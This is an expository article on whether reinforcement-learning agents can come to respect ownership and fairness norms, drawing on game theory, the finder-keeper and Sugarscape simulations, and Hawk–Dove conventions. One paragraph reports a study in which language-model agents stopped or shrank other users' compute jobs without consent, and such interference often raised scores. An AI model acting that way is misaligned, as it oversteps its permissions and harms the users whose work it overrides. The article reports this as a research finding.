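# Ownership and Fairness Norms in Reward-Maximising Agents

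## Reward, social dilemmas and the places a norm can sit in an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, through reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total over time. Agents trained this way play games, steer robots and allocate resources. Some researchers have asked whether such agents can also follow norms of ownership and fairness, such as leaving alone what belongs to others or taking no more than their share of a common resource.

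It is not obvious that reward-maximising agents can follow norms of ownership and fairness. A reinforcement learner is trained to increase a single quantity, its reward, so if taking another agent's food increases that reward, training will produce an agent that takes food. A rule against taking has to come from the payoffs of the situation, an extra term in the reward, a limit on the agent's actions, or what other agents do and teach.

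### How a reward learner learns

An agent's *policy* specifies, for each state, either one action or a probability for each available action. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards it collects from some moment on. Usually the sum is discounted, so a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

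Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, does this with a table. For every state $s$ and action $a$ the table holds a number $Q(s,a)$, the agent's current estimate of the return that will follow if it takes $a$ in $s$ and chooses its best-valued actions afterwards. The entries start as guesses, and after each step the agent corrects one of them:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

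Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the agent's new state, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in each update. Suppose an agent stands next to an apple and values picking it at 2.0. It picks the apple and receives a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has a value of 3.0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the new estimate of the value of picking is $1 + 0.9 \times 3.0 = 3.7$. The old estimate was 1.7 lower, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the agent raises it by 0.17, to 2.17. If the same thing keeps happening, the agent's estimate gradually approaches 3.7.

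That sum doesn't depend on whose apple it was. It would be the same if another agent had gathered the apple, as long as the environment still gave a reward of 1 for taking it.

An agent that always took the action it valued most would never correct its estimates of its other actions, so most Q-learners explore by acting at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network but keep the same update logic.

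### Several learners and a social dilemma

With more than one agent, the standard model is the Markov game. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted, and a separate reward function for each agent. Agent $i$'s expected return from state $s$ is then

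$$V^i_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R^i_{t+k+1} \;\Big|\; \pi,\, S_t = s\Big]$$

where $\pi$ stands for the policies of all the agents together. That dependence is what makes the multi-agent case hard. What an agent earns from a policy changes when the others change theirs, and the others are learning too. A policy that maximises an agent's return while the rest stay fixed is a best response. When every agent is playing a best response at once, the group is in a Nash equilibrium, and nobody gains by changing alone.

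An agent's *task reward* is the payoff the game itself gives it, and a *selfish learner* is an agent that learns only from its own task reward. Selfish learners do badly in a *social dilemma*, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if they all do so. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest example. Suppose two agents each keep a store of food. An agent cooperates by leaving the other's store alone and defects by raiding it. The pairs below give the row agent's payoff first.

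| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other agent cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating earns $3p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 2p$ on average and defecting earns $4p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 2p$. Defecting earns 1 more whatever $p$ is, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium when the game lasts one round. Each agent then earns 2, though each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

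This pull acts on two selfish Q-learners through the payoffs they sample. Suppose they have no memory of earlier rounds and put no weight on the future, so each update moves the value of the action taken a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. Both are defecting and value defection at 2.0, and one still values cooperation at 1.9. Sooner or later that agent explores by cooperating while the other defects. It earns 1, and its value for cooperation drops to 1.81. *Learned Collusion* (2023) describes this trap: against a partner that mostly defects, an occasional experiment confirms that defecting is best. To leave the trap, both agents must experiment at the same time.

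Q-learners tend to defect, but they can return to cooperation. In simulations of a family of Prisoner's Dilemmas, *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) found that memoryless Q-learners settled on mutual defection only when a payoff parameter was low. When it was high, they drifted in and out of cooperation, although defecting was always the better reply. This happens because each learner updates only its estimate for the action it takes, so the other estimate goes stale. If both learners start with estimates of 3.0 for cooperation and 2.95 for defection, and one defects by chance, it earns 4 and begins to prefer defection. Its partner earns less by cooperating that round and begins to defect as well. Both then earn 2 a round, which lowers their estimates for defection while those for cooperation stay the same. By the sixth round, both learners value defection less than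 cooperation, so they cooperate again until the next chance defection, without either having punished or forgiven the other. This recovery can fail. *Learned Collusion* reports that a long enough disordered spell lowers all the estimates and leaves the pair defecting for a long time.

Memory changes the incentives more. Suppose each agent sees what both did in the previous round, and one of them cooperates only if both cooperated last time. Its partner can now keep cooperating for 3 a round, or raid once for 4 and get 2 in every later round. At $\gamma = 0.9$, cooperating is worth 30 and raiding 22, and cooperating is worth more for any discount factor above one half. The repeated game therefore has cooperative equilibria, but *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), which uses these same payoffs with 2 subtracted from each, calls them notoriously hard to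 reach through self-interested reward maximisation.

Learning to cooperate is hard but possible. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners training against themselves can converge to a policy known as Pavlov, which cooperates if both agents did the same thing last round and defects otherwise. The stability of this cooperation depends on the payoffs. With the numbers in the table, a player who defects against a cooperating Pavlov player gets 4 and then 2 instead of 3 and 3, so defecting gives a slightly higher return if there is any discounting. If the reward for mutual cooperation is raised from 3 to 3.5, cooperation is stable for every discount factor above one third.

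Language-model agents, programs built on models such as Claude or GPT that carry out tasks for a user, also have trouble sharing resources. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had such agents share a compute budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. On the compute budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent reached 64% of the best achievable value, while a team whose members could message one another reached 30%. This is only partly a social dilemma. The agents were acting on users' requests, with no payoff table to learn from, and much of the loss on the compute budget was associated with inaction, as fewer members ever did anything in larger teams. But some of the behaviour was close to stealing. Agents built on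 GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Better instructions closed the gap in some settings, and in the clinic they led the teams to outperform the single agent.

### Norms, conventions and ownership

A *norm* is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow and may enforce on one another. One way to enforce a norm is a *sanction*, a penalty that one agent imposes on another for breaking it. *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies* (Saam and Harrer, 1999) takes up the account of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who emphasised that norms prescribe conduct, which may well conflict with the interests of those who must comply.

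A *convention* is weaker, a regular pattern of behaviour that each agent does best to follow as long as the others do. The philosopher David Lewis gave the example of two people whose telephone call is cut off. Each must decide whether to ring back or wait. If they share the habit that the original caller rings back, neither has any reason to break it, because both want to resume the conversation. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, "both leave the stores alone" cannot be a convention, since each agent would gain by breaking it. It can be one in the repeated game if the agents stop cooperating after a raid. A selfish learner may therefore arrive at a convention from task reward alone, and an observer could easily mistake the result for respect.

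According to *From conventions to prescriptions. Towards an integrated view of norms*, work in AI and rational-choice theory has mostly treated norms as conventions, while philosophers of law such as Hart and Kelsen treated them as prescriptions. The paper proposes an account that connects the two views, in which agents notice a regularity in what others do, some come to believe that it is required, and the norm emerges along with that belief.

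A *moral constraint* is a rule that forbids an act even where the act would bring more reward or a better total outcome. If a hungry agent would gain 5 by taking a loaf and the loaf's owner would lose 1, the theft would raise the total by 4, but a moral constraint against theft would still forbid it. Adding up payoffs would give the same verdict only if the theft itself had a negative payoff.

*Possession* means physically holding a thing, while *ownership* means having a claim to it that others are expected to respect, even when the owner does not hold it. A thief who takes the baker's loaf possesses it, but the baker still owns it. According to Fonn, Zahl and Thomsen in *Do Infants Prefer Owners over Thieves?*, possession links an agent to an object, whereas ownership links agents to one another over an object and carries rights to use it, lend it or give it away.

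Children also seem able to track possession without holding a norm about it. Infants follow who has what, but when Fonn and colleagues showed 66 of them, aged 10 to 13 months, a puppet trying to take another's box, the infants afterwards reached for the would-be taker about as often as for the owner. Earlier studies that they review found that two-year-olds protest when somebody takes their own things, and that three-year-olds also protest on behalf of others. Only protest on behalf of others looks like evidence of a norm, because a creature that was just guarding its own supplies would also protest when they were taken.

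A learning agent's simulated world will normally record who is holding a loaf, because that is a physical fact about its current state, but it may not record who owns it. Two states can look identical, with the same agent holding the same loaf, even if she baked it in one history and stole it in the other. An agent whose policy depends only on the current state cannot treat the two differently unless the designer adds ownership information to the state or gives the agent a memory.

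### Three ways to build a norm into an agent

Even if the designer has added the mark, the rule "do not raid what another agent owns" still has to sit somewhere inside the agent. Saam and Harrer set out three possibilities that the cognitive scientists Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi compared in the 1990s.

A *built-in constraint* removes actions from the agent's options. In the game of the two stores, the designer deletes "defect", so the agent can only cooperate.

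A *built-in goal* leaves every action available but gives the agent a further aim to weigh against its others. In reinforcement learning, the natural form is a moral reward, which the designer adds to the task reward or uses in its place. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi study such agents in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and fairness terms work the same way. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write a norm as a condition, an operator (obligatory, permitted or prohibited) attached to an action, and a penalty $p$, which they subtract from the agent's reward whenever the agent fails to comply. With a penalty for raiding, defection in the table yields a reward of $4-p$ or $2-p$, so cooperation becomes the better reply when $p$ exceeds 1.

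An *obligation* is a separate item in the agent's mind. The agent represents the rule as a rule and believes that it applies. Because of that belief, the agent may form the goal of complying, but it can also decide not to. The table gives Conte and Castelfranchi's assessment of all three.

| | Reliability | Taking on new norms | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Built-in constraint** | High: the agent always complies | None while it runs; the designer must add them offline | Impossible |
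| **Built-in goal** | Low: a more urgent goal can displace it | Limited; the designer should add new goals offline | Happens whenever other goals outweigh it |
| **Obligation** | Middling: the agent can give it up, at a higher cost than an ordinary goal | Possible while it runs, through new beliefs about what the norms are | Possible, as a decision to break a rule the agent recognises |

"Taking on new norms" is narrower than learning in general. A Q-learner with a penalty in its reward updates its value estimates at every step, but these updates don't give it a second norm, because the designer sets the penalties.

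A simple example shows why goals are an unreliable place for a norm. With a penalty of 1.5, a selfish learner does best to leave the other agent's store alone, because raiding it unguarded yields 4, or 2.5 after the penalty, while restraint yields 3. If the store fills up and a raid yields 6, the raid is worth 4.5 after the penalty, and the agent raids. The penalty deters raiding only while it exceeds the extra reward from a raid. A designer can raise it, but has to know in advance how large the temptation will get.

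Built-in constraints have different weaknesses. Deleting actions can express "do not take", but Conte and Castelfranchi point out that it cannot express "give back what you found" or any other rule that requires a positive act. The agent also cannot repair a constraint that turns out badly, so it would let a starving agent die even if raiding a full store were the only way to save it.

Some later designs blur the categories. *BDI* agents, a common type in this literature, reason with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes several ways of adding norms to them. The NoA architecture filters out any action that would violate a norm the agent has adopted, which amounts to a constraint. Nu-BDI attaches norms to the steps of a plan and ranks whole plans by a utility function, which treats norms much like goals.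 BOID adds obligations as a separate mental state that may conflict with the agent's desires. However, a "socially responsible" BOID agent always puts its obligations first, so in practice it cannot break a rule any more than an agent with a filter can. To violate a duty, an agent must be able to rank something above it as well as represent it. The deliberative normative agents that *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) traces back to Castelfranchi and others can do this, since they recognise norms and may adopt them or deliberately break them.

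Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, argues that a rule is a norm only if the agent can violate it. Otherwise, the agent is simply unable to do something. He also denies that norms can be reduced to rewards and penalties, and names reinforcement learning among the reductions he rejects. In his view, a duty differs from a desire in that it starts as somebody else's demand, which the agent adopts because it recognises the demand as legitimate.

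That argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and a designer who only needs the stores left alone may not care about the distinction. It could still affect behaviour. An agent that refrains because of a penalty has no reason to keep refraining once the penalty stops, and its Q-values will drift back towards raiding as it explores, whereas an agent that holds the rule as an obligation might continue to refrain. A plain Q-table can accommodate a constraint as a missing column and a goal as a change in the rewards, but it has no entry that means "forbidden", so a designer who wants a reward learner to hold an obligation must add something to the learner.

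Conte and Castelfranchi thought the richer kind of agent would prove more useful and said the hypothesis needed a computational test, which they were far from being able to run. Their group simulated simpler agents. In the finder-keeper experiments of Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998), the ownership rule was a built-in constraint, as Saam and Harrer observe.

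## A built-in ownership rule and what it did to simulated societies

The finder-keeper rule forbids an agent from attacking another agent that is eating its own food. Conte and Castelfranchi first simulated the rule in 1995. *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance* (Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci, 1998) then tested what happens when only half the agents follow it.

The agents in these simulations do not learn. Each follows one fixed routine, and Staller and Petta (2001) point out in *Introducing Emotions into the Computational Study of Social Norms* that such an agent either obeys the rule or violates it throughout the simulation. Neumann (2008) calls these agents "normative automata" in *Homo Socionicus*. We therefore can't learn from these experiments whether a reward learner would come to respect ownership, but they are useful for studying who gains and who loses once some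 or all agents respect it.

### The finder-keeper model

The world is a grid of 10 by 10 cells with joined edges, so an agent that walks off one side reappears on the other. It contains 50 agents, each with a strength of 40 at the start, and 25 food items, each worth 20 units of strength. An agent can see the four cells next to its own and smell food up to two steps away. On each turn it takes the first available action on this list:

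1. Eat, if there is food in its cell.
2. Move to free food that it sees.
3. Move towards food that it smells.
4. Attack a neighbour that is eating, if its routine allows.
5. Move to a random free cell next to it.
6. Stay where it is.

An agent loses 1 unit of strength when it moves. In an attack, the attacker and the victim each lose 4 units, and the stronger of the two gets the food. If they are equally strong, the eater keeps it. Eating takes two turns, after which a new item appears in a random cell.

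A successful attack thus gains the attacker at most 16 units, while the victim loses 4 units and a meal worth 20. This makes the model a social dilemma, because an attack can benefit the attacker but leaves the pair 8 units worse off than if the victim had eaten undisturbed. Attacks also waste time, since the thief has to start preparing the food again. Hales (2002), in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, notes that several agents can keep snatching an item from one another without anyone ever eating it.

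The three routines differ only in when they allow an attack. Under *blind aggression*, an agent with no easier way to get food attacks any eater, even one strong enough to beat it. Under *strategic aggression*, it attacks only eaters that are no stronger than itself. Under *normative aggression*, it follows the finder-keeper rule and does not attack an eater that owns the food it is eating.

To make the rule usable, the program flags food in an agent's territory (the cells around it) as belonging to that agent, and every agent can read the flags. A claim lasts even when the owner walks away, but according to Neumann, normative agents may eat unattended food that belongs to someone else, although others may attack them while they do so. The rule protects owners only while they are eating, so it gives them less than full ownership.

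### When every agent keeps the rule

Each experiment consisted of 100 matches of 2000 turns. The researchers recorded the agents' average strength at the end, the standard deviation of strength across agents (their measure of inequality) and the number of attacks per match. Saam and Harrer later reprogrammed the model, with agents acting one after another instead of all at once. The table gives both sets of results for societies where every agent uses the same routine.

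| Routine | Version | Average strength | Inequality | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Original | 4287 | 1443 | 9235 |
| Blind | Replication | 4848 | 1690 | 14,134 |
| Strategic | Original | 4727 | 1775 | 4634 |
| Strategic | Replication | 5962 | 1967 | 5798 |
| Normative | Original | 5585 | 604 | 3018 |
| Normative | Replication | 7405 | 404 | 1809 |

The normative society was the strongest, the most equal and the most peaceful in both versions. Hales found the same ranking in a third version, which picked agents at random to act. Strategic aggression roughly halved the number of attacks in the original version, but it produced the most unequal society because strong agents were safe from attack and kept getting stronger.

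Much of the normative agents' advantage over the blind ones came from fighting less. Each attack used 8 units of strength, so the 50 blind agents lost about 1480 units each over 9235 attacks, while the normative agents lost about 480 each over 3018. That difference of about 1000 units accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap in average strength. By the same calculation, fighting less explains under a third of the normative society's lead over the strategic one. The rest must come from something else, probably meals that agents could finish undisturbed.

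### Rule-followers among cheaters

In the mixed populations, 25 agents kept the rule and 25, which the papers call cheaters, used the strategic routine. Castelfranchi and colleagues gave the rule-followers a memory. A rule-follower that was attacked while eating its own food marked the attacker as a cheater and from then on used the strategic routine against it. In a further experiment, rule-followers also shared their lists of cheaters with neighbours they had not marked as cheaters. The first row of the table comes from the 1995 model, in which rule-followers had no memory and spared everyone.

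| What rule-followers know | Rule-followers' strength | Cheaters' strength | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about who cheats | 2634 | 5897 | 4266 |
| Who has attacked them | 3764 | 5973 | 4869 |
| Also what their neighbours know | 4734 | 4968 | 4851 |

Without memory, rule-followers ended with less than half the strength they reached in a society of their own kind. Cheaters did better than they would have among other cheaters, because half the population spared them whenever they ate their own food and they did not spare others in return. The rule helped the group when everyone kept it, but in this mixed society it hurt the agents that kept it, and average strength was 4266, lower than the 4727 of a society in which nobody keeps the rule.

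Sharing information nearly closed the gap between rule-followers and cheaters by shifting strength from one group to the other. As the bottom two rows of the table show, rule-followers gained 970 units, cheaters lost 1005, and the average hardly moved. The total number of attacks also stayed almost the same, because cheaters made fewer (2417, down from 3142) and rule-followers made more (2031, up from 1284). Castelfranchi and colleagues describe the effect of sharing information as a redistribution of the burden of the norm. They also varied how crowded the grid was, and found that rule-followers who did not share information never caught up with cheaters, even in the most crowded worlds.

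The benefit of private memory is less certain than the benefit of sharing. In Hales's version, memory alone raised rule-followers only from 2800 to 2870, while cheaters were at 5329. With sharing, rule-followers reached 3880 and cheaters fell to 4317. Hales did not investigate why his figures differed from the originals.

He did put rule-followers ahead by dividing the agents into visible groups and having rule-followers judge whole groups, so that one attack gave every member of the attacker's group a bad reputation. When one group was all cheaters and the other all rule-followers, the rule-followers reached 4559 and the cheaters 3730, because a single victim's experience was enough to warn against all 25 cheaters. After he swapped one agent from each group, the rule-followers reached only 3993, against 4146 for the cheaters, and inequality among the rule-followers rose from 713 to 1791.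 Both groups soon had a bad reputation, so rule-followers stopped sparing one another and everyone behaved like a strategic agent. The agents could not lie and could never clear a bad reputation, which makes the mechanism more reliable but less forgiving than gossip among people.

Saam and Harrer doubt that this kind of retaliation enforces a norm. They argue that the finder-keeper rule was never imposed on the cheaters, so the cheaters cannot break it or be sanctioned for breaking it. If anyone violates the rule, it is the rule-followers, when they attack a cheater that is eating its own food. On this reading, the rule has become a pact that covers only its supporters.

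Their own version applies the rule to everyone and has half the agents, the in-group, enforce it. An in-group agent that sees an outsider attack someone nearby gives up 4 units to take 6 from the attacker. It also gains a point of power, which makes food that appears in its cell more nourishing. In-group agents start with twice the outsiders' strength, but the program taxes them one unit per turn and shares the proceeds among everyone.

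This put the in-group ahead of blind outsiders, 3717 to 3437. But the in-group lost to strategic outsiders, 2086 to 6195, because the outsiders stole the larger meals that power had brought. Saam and Harrer call the model incomplete because agents accumulate power and never use it up. Saam and Harrer had also not yet tested how much the results depend on the numbers they chose.

### The same rule with inheritance

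In the original model, everyone starts with the same strength and new food falls at random. Saam and Harrer suspected that the rule equalised strength only because the society was fairly equal to begin with, so they let agents have heirs. Once every 100 turns, each agent has a chance to pair up with a neighbour. The two pool their strength, divide it between two children and die, and the children take their places. The children received equal shares in one experiment, and 90% and 10% in the other.

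| Routine | Inequality, equal shares | Inequality, 90:10 shares | Average strength, 90:10 shares | Inequality divided by average, 90:10 shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 202 | 7662 | 4852 | 1.58 |
| Strategic | 244 | 9304 | 5958 | 1.56 |
| Normative | 77 | 11,392 | 7404 | 1.54 |

With equal shares, the normative society was again the most equal. With unequal shares, it had the highest inequality of the three and blind aggression had the lowest, but the normative society was still the strongest and had by far the fewest attacks. Saam and Harrer conclude that the finder-keeper rule reduces inequality in egalitarian societies and increases it in most inegalitarian ones. They trace this argument back to Marx, who held that norms serve the interests of the ruling class.

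That conclusion depends on how one measures inequality. If every agent's strength doubled, the standard deviation would double too, even though each agent's share would stay the same. Average strength was about 50% higher in the normative society than in the blind one, and so was the standard deviation. The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing the standard deviation by average strength, and on that measure the three routines are almost equal. The rule widened the gap between rich and poor in units of strength, but it did not give the rich a noticeably larger share.

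The stronger agent wins every fight in this model, so theft never moves food from a strong agent to a weaker one. Blind aggression kept the gap smaller, but it could have done so only by making everyone poorer, which is hard to see as a gain in fairness.

A second set of experiments gave more food to those who already had more. When a new item fell in an occupied cell, its value depended on the strength $s$ of the agent there:

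$$v_t = 20 + \beta\,(s_{t-1} - 40)$$

with a minimum of 20. At $\beta = 0.2$, an agent with a strength of 1040 would receive an item worth 220. To stop strength from exploding, agents could eat only 20 units every two turns, much as a family of hunters would take weeks to get through a mammoth.

At $\beta = 0.2$ the rule still reduced inequality, which was 2275 in the normative society and 4832 in the blind one. At $\beta = 10$ the normative society was slightly more unequal, at 7879 against 7651. In a third experiment Saam and Harrer removed the limit on eating and set $\beta$ at 0.0375. Inequality was 331,122 in the normative society and 192,707 in the blind one, but they advise caution because the values were so extreme. The choice of measure matters even more here, because average strength in the normative society was more than three times that in the blind one. Relative to average strength,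 inequality in the normative society was half as large (0.39 against 0.78).

The two inheritance experiments give firmer evidence that respect for ownership is not the same as fairness. The normative agents followed the same rule in both, with about the same number of attacks (1835 and 1808) and the same average strength. Yet inequality was 77 when parents divided their strength equally and 11,392 when they did not. The finder-keeper rule protects what an agent has, however the agent got it. Most of the reduction in inequality came from dividing estates equally, which also cut inequality among blind agents from 1690 to 202. A designer who wants a fair distribution therefore has to specify it separately.

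### A possession rule that agents pass on

In all these experiments the designer decided which agents followed the rule, and agents could not adopt or drop it. Flentge, Polani and Uthmann (2001), in *Modelling the Emergence of Possession Norms using Memes*, let the rule spread or die out. They built on Sugarscape, a simulated landscape devised by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, in which agents gather sugar, use some at every step, have children and starve if they run out. Each run began with 400 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, where sugar grew back by one unit per step up to a limit that varied by cell.

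An agent can mark an unmarked cell as its own, and the mark lasts until the agent dies. Whether others respect the mark depends on a *meme*, Richard Dawkins's word for a piece of culture that people pass on by imitation. An agent with the possession meme marks cells and never takes sugar from a cell that another agent has marked. This is closer to ownership than the finder-keeper rule is, because the claim holds while the owner is away. Children get their memes from their parents. Neighbours also influence one another through eleven cultural traits, only two of which affect behaviour. After each move, an agent picks one trait at random for each neighbour and changes the neighbour's version to match its own.

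The first experiments compared populations in which everyone had the possession meme with populations in which nobody did. Flentge and colleagues ran each setting 100 times for 2000 steps, varying how much sugar agents needed and how far they could see. Without the meme, populations survived only when each agent needed two units of sugar per step, the lowest setting. With it, they often survived harsher conditions, especially if agents could see far enough to find their own cells again. Marked cells had time to fill up before anyone harvested them. An agent that needs two units per step can live by walking back and forth between its own two cells, collecting two units each time. Without claims, agents usually gathered less and often had too little sugar to have children.

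When sugar needs were low, the landscape supported fewer agents with the ownership meme than without it, about 150 fewer at the lowest setting. Owners left sugar in cells they had lost sight of, and nobody else would take it, so it went to waste once those cells were full.

Next, the researchers gave the meme to half the agents and let it compete. It took over in only two runs and disappeared in the rest, and the populations then died out about as often as those that never had it. In one run described in detail, the meme held its share while the population was shrinking. When numbers began to recover, the agents without it had far more children because they could gather sugar anywhere. By the time the population peaked at about 600, only 10 to 20% of agents still had the meme. It vanished in the next decline, and the population died out soon afterwards. Unlike the cheaters in the finder-keeper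 model, who only ended up stronger than the rule-followers, the agents that ignored claims here replaced those that respected them and then starved.

Punishment could prevent this. In the next experiments, when an agent with the possession meme saw another take sugar from someone else's cell, it removed four units from the offender and lost nothing by doing so. Survival improved, and in every run where the population survived, all the agents had the possession meme by the end. The effect was strongest when agents could see far, because each theft then had more witnesses and drew more fines. When only about a quarter of the population punished at the start, the fine had to be roughly twice as high to have the same effect.

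The researchers then made each punishment take four units from the punisher as well as twelve from the offender. A second meme now determined whether an agent punished, and half the agents started with it. Agents that respected claims but left the punishing to others had the same protection without losing those units, so the punishing meme declined from the start. This is known as the second-order free-rider problem. The possession meme spread well at first, but it lost its advantage if too few punishers were left, and survival became less frequent. Flentge and colleagues mention two possible remedies, which they did not test. Agents could also punish those who fail to punish, or an institution could spread the punishers' losses over everyone.

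In another version of the simulation, memes spread when the poorer of two neighbours copied the richer. This is the closest any of these models comes to learning from reward, although the agents copy richer neighbours without working out what made them rich. Without sanctions, copying the rich made respect for possession disappear faster, because agents that ignored claims were doing better. With free sanctions, it helped the rule become established, and populations survived more often than when agents copied regardless of wealth.

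## When reward learners come to respect possession without a moral term

Unlike the agents that copied richer neighbours, a reinforcement learner adjusts its behaviour based on its own rewards. Even if it receives only its task reward, it may learn that taking another agent's loaf does not increase its total reward.

David Hume thought that human property began in much the same way. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), he argued that people came to leave one another's goods alone without promising to, because each saw that it was in his own interest as long as others did the same. The practice took hold gradually as people felt the inconvenience of breaking it. He compared them to two men who row a boat in time with each other although neither has promised to. This account only requires agents that pursue their own interests and learn from experience, as reinforcement learners do.

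### A convention about who fights

The Hawk–Dove game is a mathematical version of Hume's idea. The biologist John Maynard Smith and his colleagues devised it in the 1970s to explain how animals settle contests over food and territory. *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2020) notes that the economist Robert Sugden later extended the game to people by replacing biological fitness with utility and natural selection with learning.

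Two agents compete for a resource. A Hawk fights for it, while a Dove yields to a Hawk and shares with another Dove. If the resource is worth 4 and the loser of a fight gets $-6$, two Hawks with equal chances of winning each get $(4-6)/2 = -1$ on average.

| | Other fights | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent fights** | −1, −1 | 4, 0 |
| **Agent yields** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

An agent does better to fight an opponent that will yield and to yield to one that will fight, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is always better. If the agents cannot tell which kind of opponent they are facing, the stable outcome is for all of them to fight with the same probability $p$. Fighting then earns $-p + 4(1-p)$ on average, and yielding earns $2(1-p)$. The two are equal at $p = 2/3$, where each agent earns an average of 2/3 per encounter and almost half of all encounters end in a fight.

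Now suppose both agents can see which of them had the thing first, and each is first in half of its encounters. They can follow the rule "owner fights, intruder yields", where the owner is the first possessor. Nobody gets hurt, and each agent earns 4 as owner and 0 as intruder, an average of 2. A Hawk that invades this population also earns 4 as owner, but it earns −1 as intruder because owners fight back, so it averages 1.5. An invading Dove earns 2 as owner and 0 as intruder, an average of 1. Selfish agents therefore have no reason to abandon the rule, which biologists call the bourgeois strategy.

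Selfish learners can find this rule by trial and error if they keep separate values for their actions as owner and as intruder. Suppose owners happen to fight 80% of the time. An intruder then earns 0 on average by fighting and 0.4 by yielding, so intruders learn to yield more. Once intruders fight only 40% of the time, an owner earns 2 on average by fighting and 1.2 by yielding, so owners learn to fight more, which gives intruders even more reason to yield. A chance imbalance can therefore grow until owners always fight and intruders always yield.

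The imbalance can also grow in the other direction. If everyone follows the reverse rule, "owner yields, intruder fights", each agent again averages 2 and an invading Hawk again gets 1.5. This rule is just as stable, even though agents must hand over whatever they hold to the next one that comes along.

Either convention requires a large penalty for losing a fight. If the penalty were 2 instead of 6, two Hawks would earn 1 each, and an intruder would do better to fight an owner than to yield and get nothing. The game would then be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The penalty for fighting was also small compared with the value of a meal in the finder-keeper simulations, which helps explain why agents gained so much by ignoring the rule there.

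The average of 2 also assumes that agents take turns at being first. An agent that always arrived second would earn 0 in every encounter. In the bare game it would still yield, because fighting would earn it −1. But Fabbri and colleagues cite the biologist Alan Grafen's warning that individuals who keep losing under a convention eventually have no incentive to respect it, which he called the desperado effect.

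### Which rule people choose

Fabbri and colleagues cite a survey of 100 papers on animal contests in which 84 species followed the owner-fights rule and only one followed the reverse. Biologists have suggested that possessors may be better fighters, or may value a territory more because they already know where to find food in it. They have also suggested that the reverse rule may be self-defeating, because an intruder that wins something becomes its owner and must give it up to the next intruder. All these explanations add assumptions to the bare game.

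Fabbri and colleagues wanted to know whether people would favour owners even without such additions. They had 474 participants, mostly university students in Rome, play a version of the game for 30 rounds in groups of six, with a random partner from the group each round. The prize was 50 tokens, a fight cost 100, and sharing carried a small cost of 10. Before each contest, one player in every pair was singled out in one of five ways:

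| Treatment | Who stood out | Did that player hold the tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | A player the computer chose at random | Yes |
| Labor | The player who set more on-screen sliders correctly in one minute | Yes |
| Treasure Trove | The first player to find and enter a hidden code | Yes |
| Master Red | The first player to find and enter a hidden code, who received a colour label | No |
| Lucky Red | A player who received a colour label at random | No |

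The instructions never mentioned property or possession. In theory, groups could have based a rule on any visible difference, and they should have been as likely to settle on one rule as on the other.

The participants behaved differently. Random colours were almost useless for coordination, and only one of the 15 Lucky Red groups clearly settled on a convention. In the other four treatments, the player who stood out fought more often than the opponent, and possession never led a population to the reverse rule. Players who had won the tokens by working or searching defended them more often than players who had been given them. Winning a colour in the treasure hunt produced about as much coordination as winning the tokens, so people may have respected the achievement as much as the possession.

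Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that their students may have brought ideas about property into the laboratory. An untrained reinforcement learner has no such ideas, so its position is closer to that of the Lucky Red players, although it can practise for far more than 30 rounds. The game gives it a reason to settle on some convention, but a designer cannot count on that convention being the one where owners keep their things.

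### When taking pays

In the Hawk–Dove game, the prize already exists. Most property has to be produced, and a producer may stop if others keep taking the product. Shiravand and André study this problem with the Producer–Scrounger game in *Human-Like Moral Decisions by Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). The producer decides whether to make a resource, and if it does, the scrounger decides whether to take it. The numbers below are illustrative, but they follow the paper's order of payoffs.

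| What happens | Producer | Scrounger | Total | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is produced | 1 | 1 | 2 | Unproductive |
| The scrounger leaves the resource | 2 | 1 | 3 | Private property |
| The scrounger takes the resource | 0 | 5 | 5 | Utilitarian |

Taking lowers the producer's payoff by 2 and raises the scrounger's by 4, so it raises the total. But if two rational, selfish players meet only once, the scrounger will take, and the producer, expecting this, will produce nothing because that gives it a higher payoff.

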